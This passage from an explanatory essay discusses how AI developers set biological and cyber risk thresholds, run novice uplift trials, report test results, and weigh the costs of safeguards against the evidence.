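The limits of 2.8 and 5, like any such limits, depend on assumptions about how many people would try to cause harm and how much they could do. In a note on the policy's May update, Anthropic explains that its main biological concern was large numbers of people using an unguarded model. It thought they were more likely to get access through a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, than by stealing the model. The stricter measures therefore included filters on dangerous requests, continued searches for jailbreaks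 and exemptions for trusted users. These measures reduce the number of people who can use the model for harm, which the trial did not measure.

The decision was sensible given such thin evidence. Such a rule also gives developers a good reason to run larger trials, because a small trial will rarely rule out a risk. Its weakness is that the developer decides what counts as ruling one out.

Anthropic has since loosened the link between thresholds and commitments. It still plans to maintain the ASL-3 measures, but since February 2026 its policy has no longer listed the safeguards for each future level. The policy instead recommends that developers across the industry provide a "strong argument" that risk is low. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the recommendations on its own, because if careful developers paused, those with the weakest protections would determine the pace of development.

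### The same reasoning in cyber

In August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached its "Critical" cyber threshold. A model meets this threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) cites internal evaluations from the previous few days and expert assessments. It does not mention a trial with novices, and the threshold would not require one.

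OpenAI announced the conclusion the day after reaching it. The company tightened security and paused internal work with Astra that did not meet the new requirements. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company also paused one kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned training run of that kind on hold. OpenAI gives two reasons, the finding about Astra and a separate security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, so the finding alone may not have been enough to prompt these pauses.

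A developer can act this quickly in cyber because it can test the AI alone and get results within days. The corresponding test in biology, of whether a novice could do the laboratory work, takes far longer.

### Whether trials can keep up

In an essay for METR, Luca Righetti draws five lessons from the Active Site trial. Two of them are that careful trials do not fit commercial release schedules and that developers should build safeguards before a trial shows they need them.

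Companies often have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. The trials Righetti proposes would therefore run every six months and cover several models at once, with benchmarks to test each release in between. Developers could share the cost. Most of it is fixed, so letting participants use one more model adds little. Measuring that model's separate effect would cost much more, because that would require another group of participants.

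The proposal depends on developers being able to revise a release decision. If a trial shows that a model on a company's own servers needs stronger safeguards, the company can add them, and a few months of somewhat higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely. But developers cannot recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

A more basic objection is that by the time any trial is published, people have stopped using the models it tested. RAND published its re-test with agents five months after its trial of chatbots ended, and by then the trial's results no longer reflected what a novice could do. If a laboratory trial takes two months, its results take another six to appear, and a new trial starts every six months, the latest published evidence will always be about models 8 to 14 months old. In RAND's case, a gap of eight months between models was enough to reverse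 the result.

The objection is much stronger against reassuring results than against alarming ones. If novices can do something dangerous with last year's model, they can probably do it with this year's, unless safeguards or defences have improved, whereas their failure last year is only weak evidence that they would fail this year. Results for people without AI also stay relevant longer. Experts used to disagree about how well novices could do laboratory work, and Righetti argues that the trial's baseline would make it easier to interpret a future finding that AI adds, say, 15 percentage points.

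Trial results will often arrive too late to help a developer decide when to start building safeguards. Righetti distinguishes the date when that work should start from the date when the safeguards must work reliably. Filters for dangerous biology questions probably took teams of engineers months to develop. A company that introduces filters early can also find out how often they block legitimate scientists, and fix that before the filters become essential. Results from a later trial could then show whether to tighten or relax them.

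### What developers should report

Outsiders can judge such decisions only if developers explain what they tested and how they used the results. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a reporting standard with 28 criteria for chemical and biological tests. They wrote it for benchmarks, and the first version gives only preliminary guidance on uplift studies, based on interviews with people who had run them.

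The guidance asks researchers to report:

- how they chose the task and what it leaves out
- how they defined and recruited novices
- what size of effect the study could detect
- which models and safeguards participants had, and what training in AI use
- how the researchers prevented and monitored rule-breaking, such as secret AI use

Many interviewees considered written tasks a "highly dubious" stand-in for a realistic route to harm. That concern applies to the trial behind Anthropic's May 2025 decision, which was written. The standard also mentions that trial as a useful test whose value may be limited if outsiders cannot examine its methods.

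The criteria on interpreting results address the problem of developers judging their own evidence. A report should state which results would have led to a higher risk rating and whether the developer registered this in advance. It should also say how long staff had to consider the results before release and whether they disagreed. In one invented example, any three of five warning signs would raise the rating, and one of those signs is a novice uplift of at least 30 percentage points, so even a very large effect in a trial would not raise the rating by itself.

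None of the 28 criteria covers how many people might attempt an attack or how much harm a successful attack would do. A developer could therefore meet the whole standard without explaining how it inferred risk from capability. Righetti co-authored both STREAM and the Active Site trial, so the standard and the essay are not independent views on what trials should show.

### Borrowed reassurance and borrowed alarm

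When a field has no trial, decision-makers may borrow a result from another field, which can lead them to underestimate or overestimate the risk. In 2025, anyone reassured about biology by RAND's weak results for chatbots would have missed the large gains on written biology questions, and anyone reassured about hacking by the laboratory result would have been wrong within a year. Today it is easier to make the opposite mistake and assume that agents can help as much with laboratory work as they did with hacking.

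Which mistake is worse depends on the costs. Suppose biological safeguards cost $20 million a year, including the legitimate work they block, and would prevent $1 billion of harm if the model turned out to be dangerous. They are worth having if the chance that the model is dangerous is above 2%, because 2% of $1 billion is $20 million. The company should therefore keep the safeguards even if a reassuring cyber result lowers its estimate from 10% to 5%, and add them if an alarming result raises it from 1% to 3%.

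Weak evidence from another field can therefore justify cheap precautions against severe harm, but it can rarely justify removing them. Expensive measures need stronger evidence. If withholding a model cost $500 million, the chance of danger would have to exceed 50% to justify it, and a result from hacking should seldom raise an estimate about laboratory work that far.

A false alarm about a model's risk can lead a developer to add safeguards that hinder useful work. Filters can block questions from scientists working on vaccines, and restrictions on hacking can keep a model from people who defend networks. Safeguards also take computing power. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much as the work it monitors. If developers often raise false alarms, people may also ignore a justified one.

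Still, a company can usually correct a false alarm by relaxing a filter when better evidence arrives. If the company was falsely reassured about a model on its own servers, it can tighten the filter, provided it finds out before anyone does serious harm. It cannot correct that mistake if it has released the model's weights.
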